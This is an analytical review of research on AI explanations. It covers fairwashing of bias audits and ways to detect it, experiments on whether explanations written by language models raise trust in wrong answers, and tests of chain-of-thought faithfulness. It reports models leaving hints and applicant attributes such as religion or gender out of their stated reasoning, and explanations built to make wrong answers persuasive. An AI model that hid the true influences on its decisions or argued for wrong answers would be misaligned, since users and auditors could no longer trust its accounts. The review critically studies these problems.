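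Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. The bail experiment offers some support, since 10 of the 11 students who could read the model rejected it. Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She says that on data with meaningful features, such as age and criminal record, simple and complicated models usually perform about equally well. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results led to much larger gains, because the team could find and correct faults in the data. She has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a black box, though she accepts that one could exist.

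Complicated models also create more opportunities for clerical mistakes. If people enter each of the 130 or more factors in COMPAS wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, so two people with identical histories could get different scores. Rudin thinks the main obstacle to simpler models is commercial, since a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy.

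The bail experiment also shows a limit of readable models. The explanation that won the most approval was itself a set of readable rules, and it agreed with the biased model on 98.2% of defendants. If the researchers had presented those rules as the model, they would have been perfectly faithful and most students would presumably have approved them, yet almost every defendant would have received the same prediction. A readable model shows which features it uses, but readers still have to find out how those features relate to race. They can also miss the model's mistakes, as the apartment-price experiments showed.

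### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues argue that the value of a post-hoc explanation depends on whether its provider and its recipient want the same thing. A company that builds a skin cancer detector with doctors has good reason to give them useful explanations. A bank that has refused someone a loan has an incentive to give an explanation that the applicant cannot challenge. While the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, Bordt and colleagues opposed suggestions that post-hoc explanations could satisfy legal duties of transparency.

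Bordt and colleagues begin by arguing that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Explaining a decision requires choosing what to measure, and the provider usually makes that choice. When they applied four explanation methods to the same prediction by the same model, they got markedly different accounts of which features mattered. Explanations also depend on which model is used. Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

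The claim about true reasons is too strong for some models. The bail model had a rule about black men who did not pay rent, and an explanation of that rule that omits race is wrong. If a model uses race alone, race is the true reason for every decision. The argument better suits models that combine dozens of features in complicated ways, where people can reasonably disagree about how much each feature contributed. Even then, an examiner with access to the model can often test the narrower question of whether it uses race at all.

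Bordt and colleagues then point out that an examiner who can check an explanation does not need it. To find out whether the bank's explanations reflect how its model makes decisions, she must be able to submit cases to the model and see the results. She can then measure how the model treats different groups, using cases she chooses. In the bail example, such a test would reveal any racial disparity in the predictions, regardless of the features listed in the explanation.

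This advice is persuasive for a regulator but less useful to a rejected applicant, who cannot submit thousands of cases and depends on someone else to do so. Bordt and colleagues accept that submitting cases may not settle every legal question. An examiner with the source code and training data could do more, but would need considerable staff and money. Bordt and colleagues also know of no research on whether readable models remain reliable when the provider is an opponent, although they expect such models to be harder to manipulate.

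Companies can try to deceive direct tests as well. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) observes that the pressures on a platform come from outside, through regulation and publicity, so the platform only has to appear fair. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes that auditors look for inconsistencies between two sources of information about a model. On census data, this detected one kind of manipulation 80% of the time and another 57%, so an auditor who found no inconsistency could not conclude that the company was honest.

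### Detecting fairwashed explanations

*Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, 2022) introduced FRAUD-Detect, which aims to make post-hoc explanations safer by checking whether an explanation's fidelity differs between groups of people. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, but an explanation shows it approving 60% of both. The explanation could match the model's decision for every man, but it must be wrong for at least 20% of the women. In the published tests, such differences were significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed explanations than for honest ones, and the method still worked against an opponent who knew about it and tried to evade it.

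Honest explanations can also fit one group better than another, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. The method also can't detect a misleading explanation in the case Lakkaraju and Bastani began with, where two features always agree, because an explanation that names the wrong feature still has 100% fidelity in every group.

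*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combines LIME and SHAP by multiplying the scores they give each feature. The combined score was more robust than either method alone against models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP separately. The researchers did not test it against a model designed to deceive the combination, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. They also did not test how well it explains ordinary models.

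*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) scores the explanations themselves, using a measure called AXE. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently. When the researchers repeated the experiment by Slack and colleagues, AXE always scored explanations that named the protected feature higher than those that named an irrelevant one. The models in that experiment used only the protected feature, so each had one clearly correct explanation. A model that gives race a small weight among 30 other features would be a harder test.

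It may also be possible to measure how misleading an explanation could be without deciding whether it is misleading. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) propose looking at all the explanations that match a model well and finding the range of unfairness among them. If some show a gap of two points and others a gap of 15, a company can't show that its model is fair by choosing one with a gap of two. They also found that fairwashed explanations still worked on people other than those they were made for, and even for other models, which makes them harder to detect.

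Theoretical results suggest that no refinement of these methods will catch every case of fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. It also cites a result that detecting one form of fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. These are worst-case results, so a detector could still catch careless or typical attempts, but an auditor who needs a guarantee has to examine the model itself.

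## Do explanations written by language models have the same effects?

The closest older evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task, where short arguments written by a researcher made people worse at catching the AI's errors. Newer experiments have directly tested explanations written by language models. Most measured people's decisions, but one measured belief and another stated trust.

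### Stories about income and exam results

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task as earlier studies, but with explanations in prose instead of charts and highlights. Of the 320 people recruited online, half predicted from census records whether someone earned more than a certain amount, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, and half predicted whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. One group of 80 saw only the prediction, and three other groups of 80 also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

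The researchers had GPT-4o state its prediction first and then write an explanation justifying it. They used only cases in which the prediction stayed the same whichever style of explanation they asked for, so all four groups received the same advice. The explanation appeared word by word, as it would in a chatbot, and participants could not answer until it had finished. They made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they were right.

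Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Neither hypothesis held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Explanations did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but only the neutral style differed significantly from showing the AI's prediction alone. The extremely persuasive style had less effect than the neutral one, perhaps because its exaggerations put people off. Gönül and colleagues had likewise found that confident wording did little to make invented explanations of share prices more persuasive.

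A further analysis separated right predictions from wrong ones. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every group, but the gap was widest among those who saw no explanation. People who saw explanations accepted more wrong predictions, and the increase was at least as large as for right ones. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern on beer reviews and LSAT questions. The evidence is weaker here because Marusich and colleagues looked for the pattern only after seeing the data and report no significance test for it.

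The unchanged accuracy is also less informative than it looks. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases. If explanations had made people accept five points more of its right predictions and five points more of its wrong ones, accuracy would have risen by

$$0.7 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 5 = 2 \text{ points}$$

With 80 people per group and 20 decisions each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly five points or more. It therefore rules out a large benefit or loss, but could have missed a small one.

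Language models can also turn an older kind of explanation into more readable prose. According to Marusich and colleagues, Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn SHAP scores into short stories. Members of the public found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases and understood the classifier's reasoning much better. But the stories did not change how often people agreed with the classifier's decisions.

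### Exam answers that readers could not check

People can often judge a census record or a student's prospects for themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

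The study divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the working that R1 wrote before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group read arguments that the answer was right, and the fifth read arguments on both sides, all written afterwards by a second model, DeepSeek V3. The figures for wrong answers in this table are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report.

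| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. But in their data, acceptance of right answers rose by 14 or 15 points, and acceptance of wrong answers by only two to five. This gap suggests the explanations were somewhat informative, because purely persuasive text should have raised both by similar amounts.

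The paper's main measure points the same way. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

This was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation, and between 41% and 44% in the others. Palod and colleagues attribute the 47% to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell whether an answer was right when they saw it without an explanation. This suggests that the explanations helped somewhat.

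None of these results is firm, however, because each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points between two groups. The rise in acceptance of right answers is on the edge of that range. Every difference in the column for wrong answers is well inside it, including the six-point fall with arguments on both sides. The researchers present that format as the only one that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the reasoning traces made just as many correct judgments.

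Bansal and colleagues found that two-sided explanations brought no improvement over a confidence score. Palod and colleagues did not show anyone a confidence score, so the two findings are compatible even if arguments on both sides do help people who have no other guidance.

Participants found the traces and their summaries the least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, but those who saw the full traces accepted more correct answers than any other group. A designer who removed the traces because users found them unhelpful might therefore remove something useful.

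### A favourable result on law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations with explanations from ChatGPT-5. Eighty people, in groups of 20, each answered ten questions with the help of ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
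|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Bansal and colleagues' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept right answers, and those who read them also did best when the AI was wrong, which contradicts the earlier finding. Their overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of each of the other groups (p < 0.001). Even Bansal and colleagues' explanations did no visible harm here.

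The participants may account for part of the difference. Unaided people in Bansal and colleagues' pilot averaged 67% on the full set of questions. Cohen and colleagues' participants scored 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answers, although copying every answer would have scored 60%. When the AI was wrong, they were right 27.5% of the time, little better than guessing among four options. People who struggle this much could gain a lot from any text that takes them through the problem. Cohen and colleagues' best group beat the AI's 60%, but the study cannot show complementary performance because no group worked without the AI.

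The explanations of wrong answers were also produced differently. In Bansal and colleagues' study, a researcher deliberately argued for each wrong answer, whereas a model explaining its own mistake may leave the faulty step visible or mention a fact that points to the right option. If so, ChatGPT-5's explanations would be more useful because they make a weaker case for its errors. Longer or clearer explanations could have had the same effect, and the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

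Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for overall accuracy and for how often people found the right answer when the AI was wrong, so one of the two is probably a copying error. They give pairwise comparisons only for overall accuracy. Each person saw four wrong AI answers, so 47.5% and 27.5% correspond to 38 and 22 correct responses out of 80. The gap is sizeable, but it comes from 40 people.

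The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people see a grid of patterns and choose the missing piece. One hundred people attempted ten puzzles, either unaided or with one of four kinds of AI help, and the AI was right on six. All four kinds raised accuracy well above the unaided 24.6%, but none did significantly better than showing the AI's prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, people who read an explanation by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the probability of each option. The differences between the groups were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanation and probability groups also saw predictions from different models, so the AI's mistakes may have been harder to spot in one group.

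In a smaller study, 27 people answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's prediction, again after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Some explanations were prose and others were heat maps.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction made people more accurate but did not raise their confidence. Adding the explanation made them more confident (p = 0.010), with no further gain in accuracy. One would expect this from Koehler's review, since people who consider why a claim might be true tend to become surer of it.

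Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of help depends on the task. Fok and Weld's argument about verification may explain why. A reader can check a sentence about an LSAT passage against the passage, but to check a verbal description of a pattern, she has to translate it back into shapes, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle.

### Arguments for false headlines

A person may also ask a language model whether something is true without having a decision to make. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. For 300 of the participants,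 each verdict came with an explanation by GPT-3, a model several generations old by 2026. The other 289 saw only the verdicts.

The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it defends a wrong verdict about a headline and honest if it defends a right one. They obtained both kinds by giving GPT-3 the headline and asking it to complete a sentence that began by calling the headline true or false. The "deception" therefore comes from the researchers' prompts, and it is about the news rather than how the AI works.

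The study's sample size differs between versions. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings because it also counts people who judged trivia statements instead of headlines. It lists 589 people for headlines and 610 for trivia, which add up to seven more than the reported total, a difference too small to matter. The published paper focuses on the 589 people who rated headlines and their 11,780 ratings.

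These are the average beliefs implied by the published regression.

| Headline | Right verdict | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with a right verdict, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.25. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.01 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.25. The paper's text gives this further fall as 0.72, but that number is only one of four coefficients that together make up the difference. The explanations therefore did significant additional harm, though much less than the wrong verdicts. This repeats Bansal and colleagues' finding with belief as the measure.

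For trivia, however, explanations did not significantly change how much a wrong verdict influenced people. The verdict alone influenced people more on trivia than on headlines, so explanations may have had less room to add to its influence. Some of the trivia material is also wrong. One published example classes the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and treats as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange, but flight recorders are orange. If other items contain similar mistakes, the trivia results are unreliable.

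Danry and colleagues' title is based on a different comparison. People changed their ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, a comparison that was not part of the registered plan. The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations, like false news, may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason is that a deceptive explanation usually contradicts what the reader already thinks. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point if the explanation supports the headline, but down by three if it contradicts it. Deceptive explanations would then produce larger changes even if they were no more convincing than honest ones. An earlier paper by the same group, on an experiment with 128 people, makes a weaker claim in its title, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest* (2022).

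The logical validity of an explanation also seemed to matter. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict would have to be right whenever the explanation is true. Suppose the headline is that a mayor resigned on Monday. "She handed in her resignation on Monday morning" would be a valid reason to call it true, but "She had faced criticism for months" would not, because she could have faced criticism and stayed. People believed false headlines about a quarter of a point less after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

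This qualifies the photocopier result, in which an empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours. Danry and colleagues infer that some readers noticed the gap in the argument, and recommend teaching people to recognise bad logic. But each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines. There were only 28 headlines, and those with valid explanations may have been easier to believe regardless of the logic. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also no less likely to be misled by deceptive explanations, which does not support the recommendation for training.

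People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more inclined to believe it after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). People who claimed familiarity also did worse in the earlier studies of diners and of antidepressants, though their claimed familiarity was with games or machine learning.

### Trust in wrong answers

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) considered an attacker who can alter an AI system's explanations but not its answers. They showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, each with an answer and an explanation from a language model. Ten answers were right and had ordinary ("benign") explanations. The other thirty were wrong and had "adversarial" explanations, intended to make the wrong answers look credible. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

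The main measure is what Fan and colleagues call the trust miscalibration gap:

$$\Delta T = \bar{T}_{\text{adversarial}} - \bar{T}_{\text{benign}}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average trust rating. People who recognised the wrong answers would trust them less, making the gap strongly negative. A gap near zero means people trusted wrong answers as much as right ones.

After each rating, participants also said what they had mainly based it on. They named the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, the average rating was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference of −0.06 that was not significant (p = 0.28). Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations preserve nearly all the trust that benign ones receive.

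That conclusion holds only for the selected cases. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, average trust fell from 5.76 for right answers to 4.47 for wrong ones. People often spot an error because they know the subject, and then name that knowledge, not the explanation, as the basis for their rating. Restricting the comparison to people who named the explanation therefore leaves out many of those who noticed the error.

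On easy questions, people trusted right answers more than wrong ones (4.98 versus 3.69), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more (p = 0.016). This fits Sadeghi and colleagues' argument that explanations matter most when people cannot check the answer. But every answer came with an explanation, so people may have trusted wrong answers to hard questions just as much without explanations.

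A related weakness of the design is that the adversarial cases differ from the benign ones in both the answer and the purpose of the explanation. The study would also have needed wrong answers with ordinary explanations to measure the effect of the attack. People might trust a wrong answer just as much when its explanation is ordinary, in which case an attacker would gain nothing by altering the explanation.

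Education protected people only a little. Among people with a master's degree, trust fell from 4.95 for right answers to 4.38 for wrong ones, and among those with a doctorate, it fell from 4.87 to 4.31. Both groups still rated the wrong answers above the midpoint of the scale.

Fan and colleagues call their measure behavioural, but participants only rated their trust and never had to choose an answer. The ratings therefore cannot show how many wrong answers participants would have accepted.

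### Sources, doubts and disclaimers

Palod and colleagues describe an experiment on general-knowledge questions that Kim and colleagues published in 2025. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, both correct and incorrect, which again matches the pattern Bansal and colleagues found. But sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

Sources let readers check an answer, so their benefit fits Fok and Weld's argument. Inconsistencies may work differently, because a reader who sees a text contradict itself knows that something in it is wrong, even if she knows nothing about the subject. A polished text supporting a wrong answer would not warn her in this way.

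An explanation could instead describe the model's uncertainty. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compared such explanations in a fact-checking task with ordinary explanations of the verdict and with only a number for the model's certainty. People found explanations in prose helpful, especially when the AI was right or highly confident. This finding reflects people's opinions and doesn't show how much they relied on the AI. The link with confidence is also somewhat concerning, because people most need a warning when a system is confident and wrong.

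Reminders that the AI may be mistaken have had mixed results. Palod and colleagues report that the measures Bo and colleagues tested in 2025 reduced overreliance but did not make people better at relying on the right answers. Marusich and colleagues summarise the same study more favourably. They report that a disclaimer that stayed on screen tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions.

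## Which earlier findings do not carry over to written reasoning?

In several experiments with written explanations, people accepted more of the system's wrong answers, as they had in the older studies. But much of the older evidence comes from heat maps, feature scores and lists of rules, and few researchers have compared those formats with prose on the same task. Without such comparisons, researchers have to infer from the differences between formats whether a finding carries over.

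### Pointing and arguing

A highlight can only mark something that is already in the input. At worst, highlighting praise for the special effects in a film review makes that praise seem more important than it is. A written explanation could add a false claim, such as that the reviewer has liked all the director's earlier films, and a reader would have to check it elsewhere. It can also include an argument that the evidence supports the answer, a step that viewers of a highlight have to work out themselves.

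Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared heat maps and written explanations directly. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, for which an AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia. They saw only the suggestion for 20 X-rays, and for the rest they also saw a heat map (20), a written explanation (20) or both (20). The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. A model trained on radiology reports wrote the written explanations, which described such things as where the evidence was and how severe the finding looked.

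Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with prose than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They liked prose best, and thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with prose, although the two were equally accurate.

These comparisons are between kinds of explanation, so they don't show whether prose did worse than no explanation. The clearest evidence that it did comes from cases where the suggestion was wrong but radiologists had rated its explanation as comparatively accurate. This can happen because a text can describe an X-ray quite accurately and still lead to the wrong diagnosis. In these cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the suggestion when they saw the prose than when they saw no explanation.

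Kayser and colleagues' results weaken any reassurance from Jabbour's hospital experiment, in which heat maps did no detectable further harm when the advice was biased. They also cast doubt on whether people would notice a model's bad reasoning as readily from written reasoning as Nourani and colleagues' students did when red boxes marked the grass instead of the cat. A language model that relied on the grass could still write about ears and whiskers. This second doubt is an inference, because Kayser and colleagues did not test models with a hidden fault of this kind.

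### Testing a paragraph against a model

The rules that persuaded most law students to approve the biased bail model agreed with it on 98.2% of defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani could calculate this agreement, called fidelity, because the rules give a prediction for every defendant. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. This explanation gives no cut-off and leaves open whether a longer work history would have made up for the debts, so nobody can apply it to other applicants and count how often it matches the model's decisions. Fidelity therefore has no direct equivalent for such a text, and a detector such as FRAUD-Detect, which compares fidelity between groups, can't be used on it.

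Researchers test a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early test from 2023. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and justified the wrong answers on other grounds.

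Later tests plant a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. The researchers ask each question with and without the hint and keep only the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then calculate

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all answers that changed to the hinted option}}$$

Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so no single figure describes language models in general. The rates also depend on who or what does the judging. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 changed answers, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

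The results also depend on which text the researchers examine. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of the answers written for the user. Word searches are crude, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed the hint. Still, a person who reads only the final answer will probably learn much less about what influenced it than a researcher who reads the working.

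Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that written reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short account of a very large computation has to omit something. In tests on small models, they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In many settings it changed more than 20% of the time, so in those cases the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

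They also had the models attempt each question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of attempts, independently each time, would do about as well:

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

Extra attempts barely helped with hints hidden in formatting or metadata, and users normally see one explanation rather than 16. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning also matters less to users than to someone studying the model's internals. The explanation that left out race misled the law students whether it was incomplete or unfaithful.

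Many researchers treat written reasoning as an account of how a model works. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 217 made claims that depended on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

The nearest thing to fidelity for a paragraph is how well it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models. A model might judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would say about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

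$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where *A* is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did contain information about how they decide.

Most of that information was not specific to the model being explained. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 points lower. The predictors may mainly have learned which reasons any capable model would treat as relevant. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not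 to intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations made human participants better at predicting a model's answers, and also more confident. The rules in van der Waa and colleagues' insulin study did not significantly improve people's predictions. Written explanations may therefore do better on this measure than the older results suggest, though the two studies used different tasks.

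### Omission without intent

An explanation of a classifier could be false by accident, but hiding a known bias usually took deliberate work, as it did for Slack and colleagues and for Lakkaraju and Bastani. A language model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer without anyone planning it.

Barez and colleagues describe a harmless example that Lindsey and colleagues found by tracing the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, even though nobody had any reason to hide the real method.

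Similar omissions occur in decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on screening job applicants, approving loans and admitting students. The researchers created pairs of applications meant to differ in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and looked for differences that changed the decisions. They called an influence unverbalised if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

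In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women by about three to five percentage points, usually without giving gender as a reason. In one loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

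These effects are much smaller than the bias in the bail model, and some may be artefacts. A language model wrote the variations and may have changed more than the intended attribute, and another model judged whether the reasoning cited that attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues did not show the reasoning to decision-makers, so the claim that people would approve of a biased language model more readily after reading reasons that leave out the bias is an inference from the bail experiment.

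Bordt and colleagues' condition that both sides want the same thing offers less protection with written reasoning, because a well-meaning hospital could unknowingly pass on a misleading account. Their advice to submit cases to the model and compare the results carries over well. Arcuschin and colleagues found these influences this way, and nobody could have found them by reading one refusal, since high debts are a good reason to refuse a loan.

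### When the model is usually right

Bansal and colleagues could match the AI's accuracy to people's, but language models now do far better than most of their users on many hard questions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that very few people could attempt. This is OpenAI's own figure, and a benchmark score does not show how often the model is wrong in everyday use. But most people who ask such a model a hard mathematical question have no comparable answer of their own.

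Average accuracy can hide more harm from explanations when the model is rarely wrong. With Bansal and colleagues' review classifier, which was right 84% of the time, a one-point gain on right advice cancelled a 5.25-point loss on wrong advice. With a model that is right 98% of the time, the same gain would cancel a 49-point loss, so an explanation could stop people from catching nearly half of all the errors and leave the average unchanged. A researcher would also need 5,000 decisions to observe 100 with wrong advice, compared with 625 at 84% accuracy. Deliberately adding errors to the experiment would reduce the number needed, but participants may then become more suspicious than they would be in real use.

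The older overreliance rates are therefore poor estimates for this situation. Someone who can correctly judge 82% of beer reviews without help has a good chance of noticing a wrong label. A user who can't solve the problem at all may have only the explanation to judge by, and Fan and colleagues' participants did trust wrong answers more when the questions were hard. But when the model is so much better than its user, accepting every answer also works well on average, so the older finding that people follow advice too readily matters mainly for rare errors with serious consequences.

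The accuracy gap between AI and people varies from question to question. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

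In a later round, separate groups saw different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people who saw its search results and quotations from web pages were more accurate than unaided people when its verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw its reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Neither the overall verdict alone nor the reasoning without a verdict significantly lowered accuracy. So on questions where people could compete with the AI, showing an argument with a verdict had much the same effect as in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task.

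Jain and colleagues suggest leaving the confident cases to the AI and the rest to people. This division of work was right 89.3% of the time, or 91.3% when the people saw the quotations, which beat the AI alone. But the published figures imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were on sentences where it was more confident, and nobody would review those sentences under this arrangement.

With practice, the quotations also stopped helping people on the uncertain sentences. In a third round, people's unaided accuracy over the full set had risen to 82.7%, and seeing the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Whether a finding about explanations carries over can therefore depend on the users' current skill, even when the task and the AI stay the same.

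### Asking the model about its answer

Most people in the older studies could not ask about the explanation they saw. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) points out that fixed displays make it hard to ask follow-up questions or explore cases where the model might fail. A conversation could let users find an error that a single explanation would have hidden, but it also gives the system more chances to persuade them.

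*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a chat interface with a dashboard of explanations. Chat users understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. Adding language-model agents to improve the conversation made overreliance worse. The researchers think the explanations made people believe they understood the system more deeply than they did.

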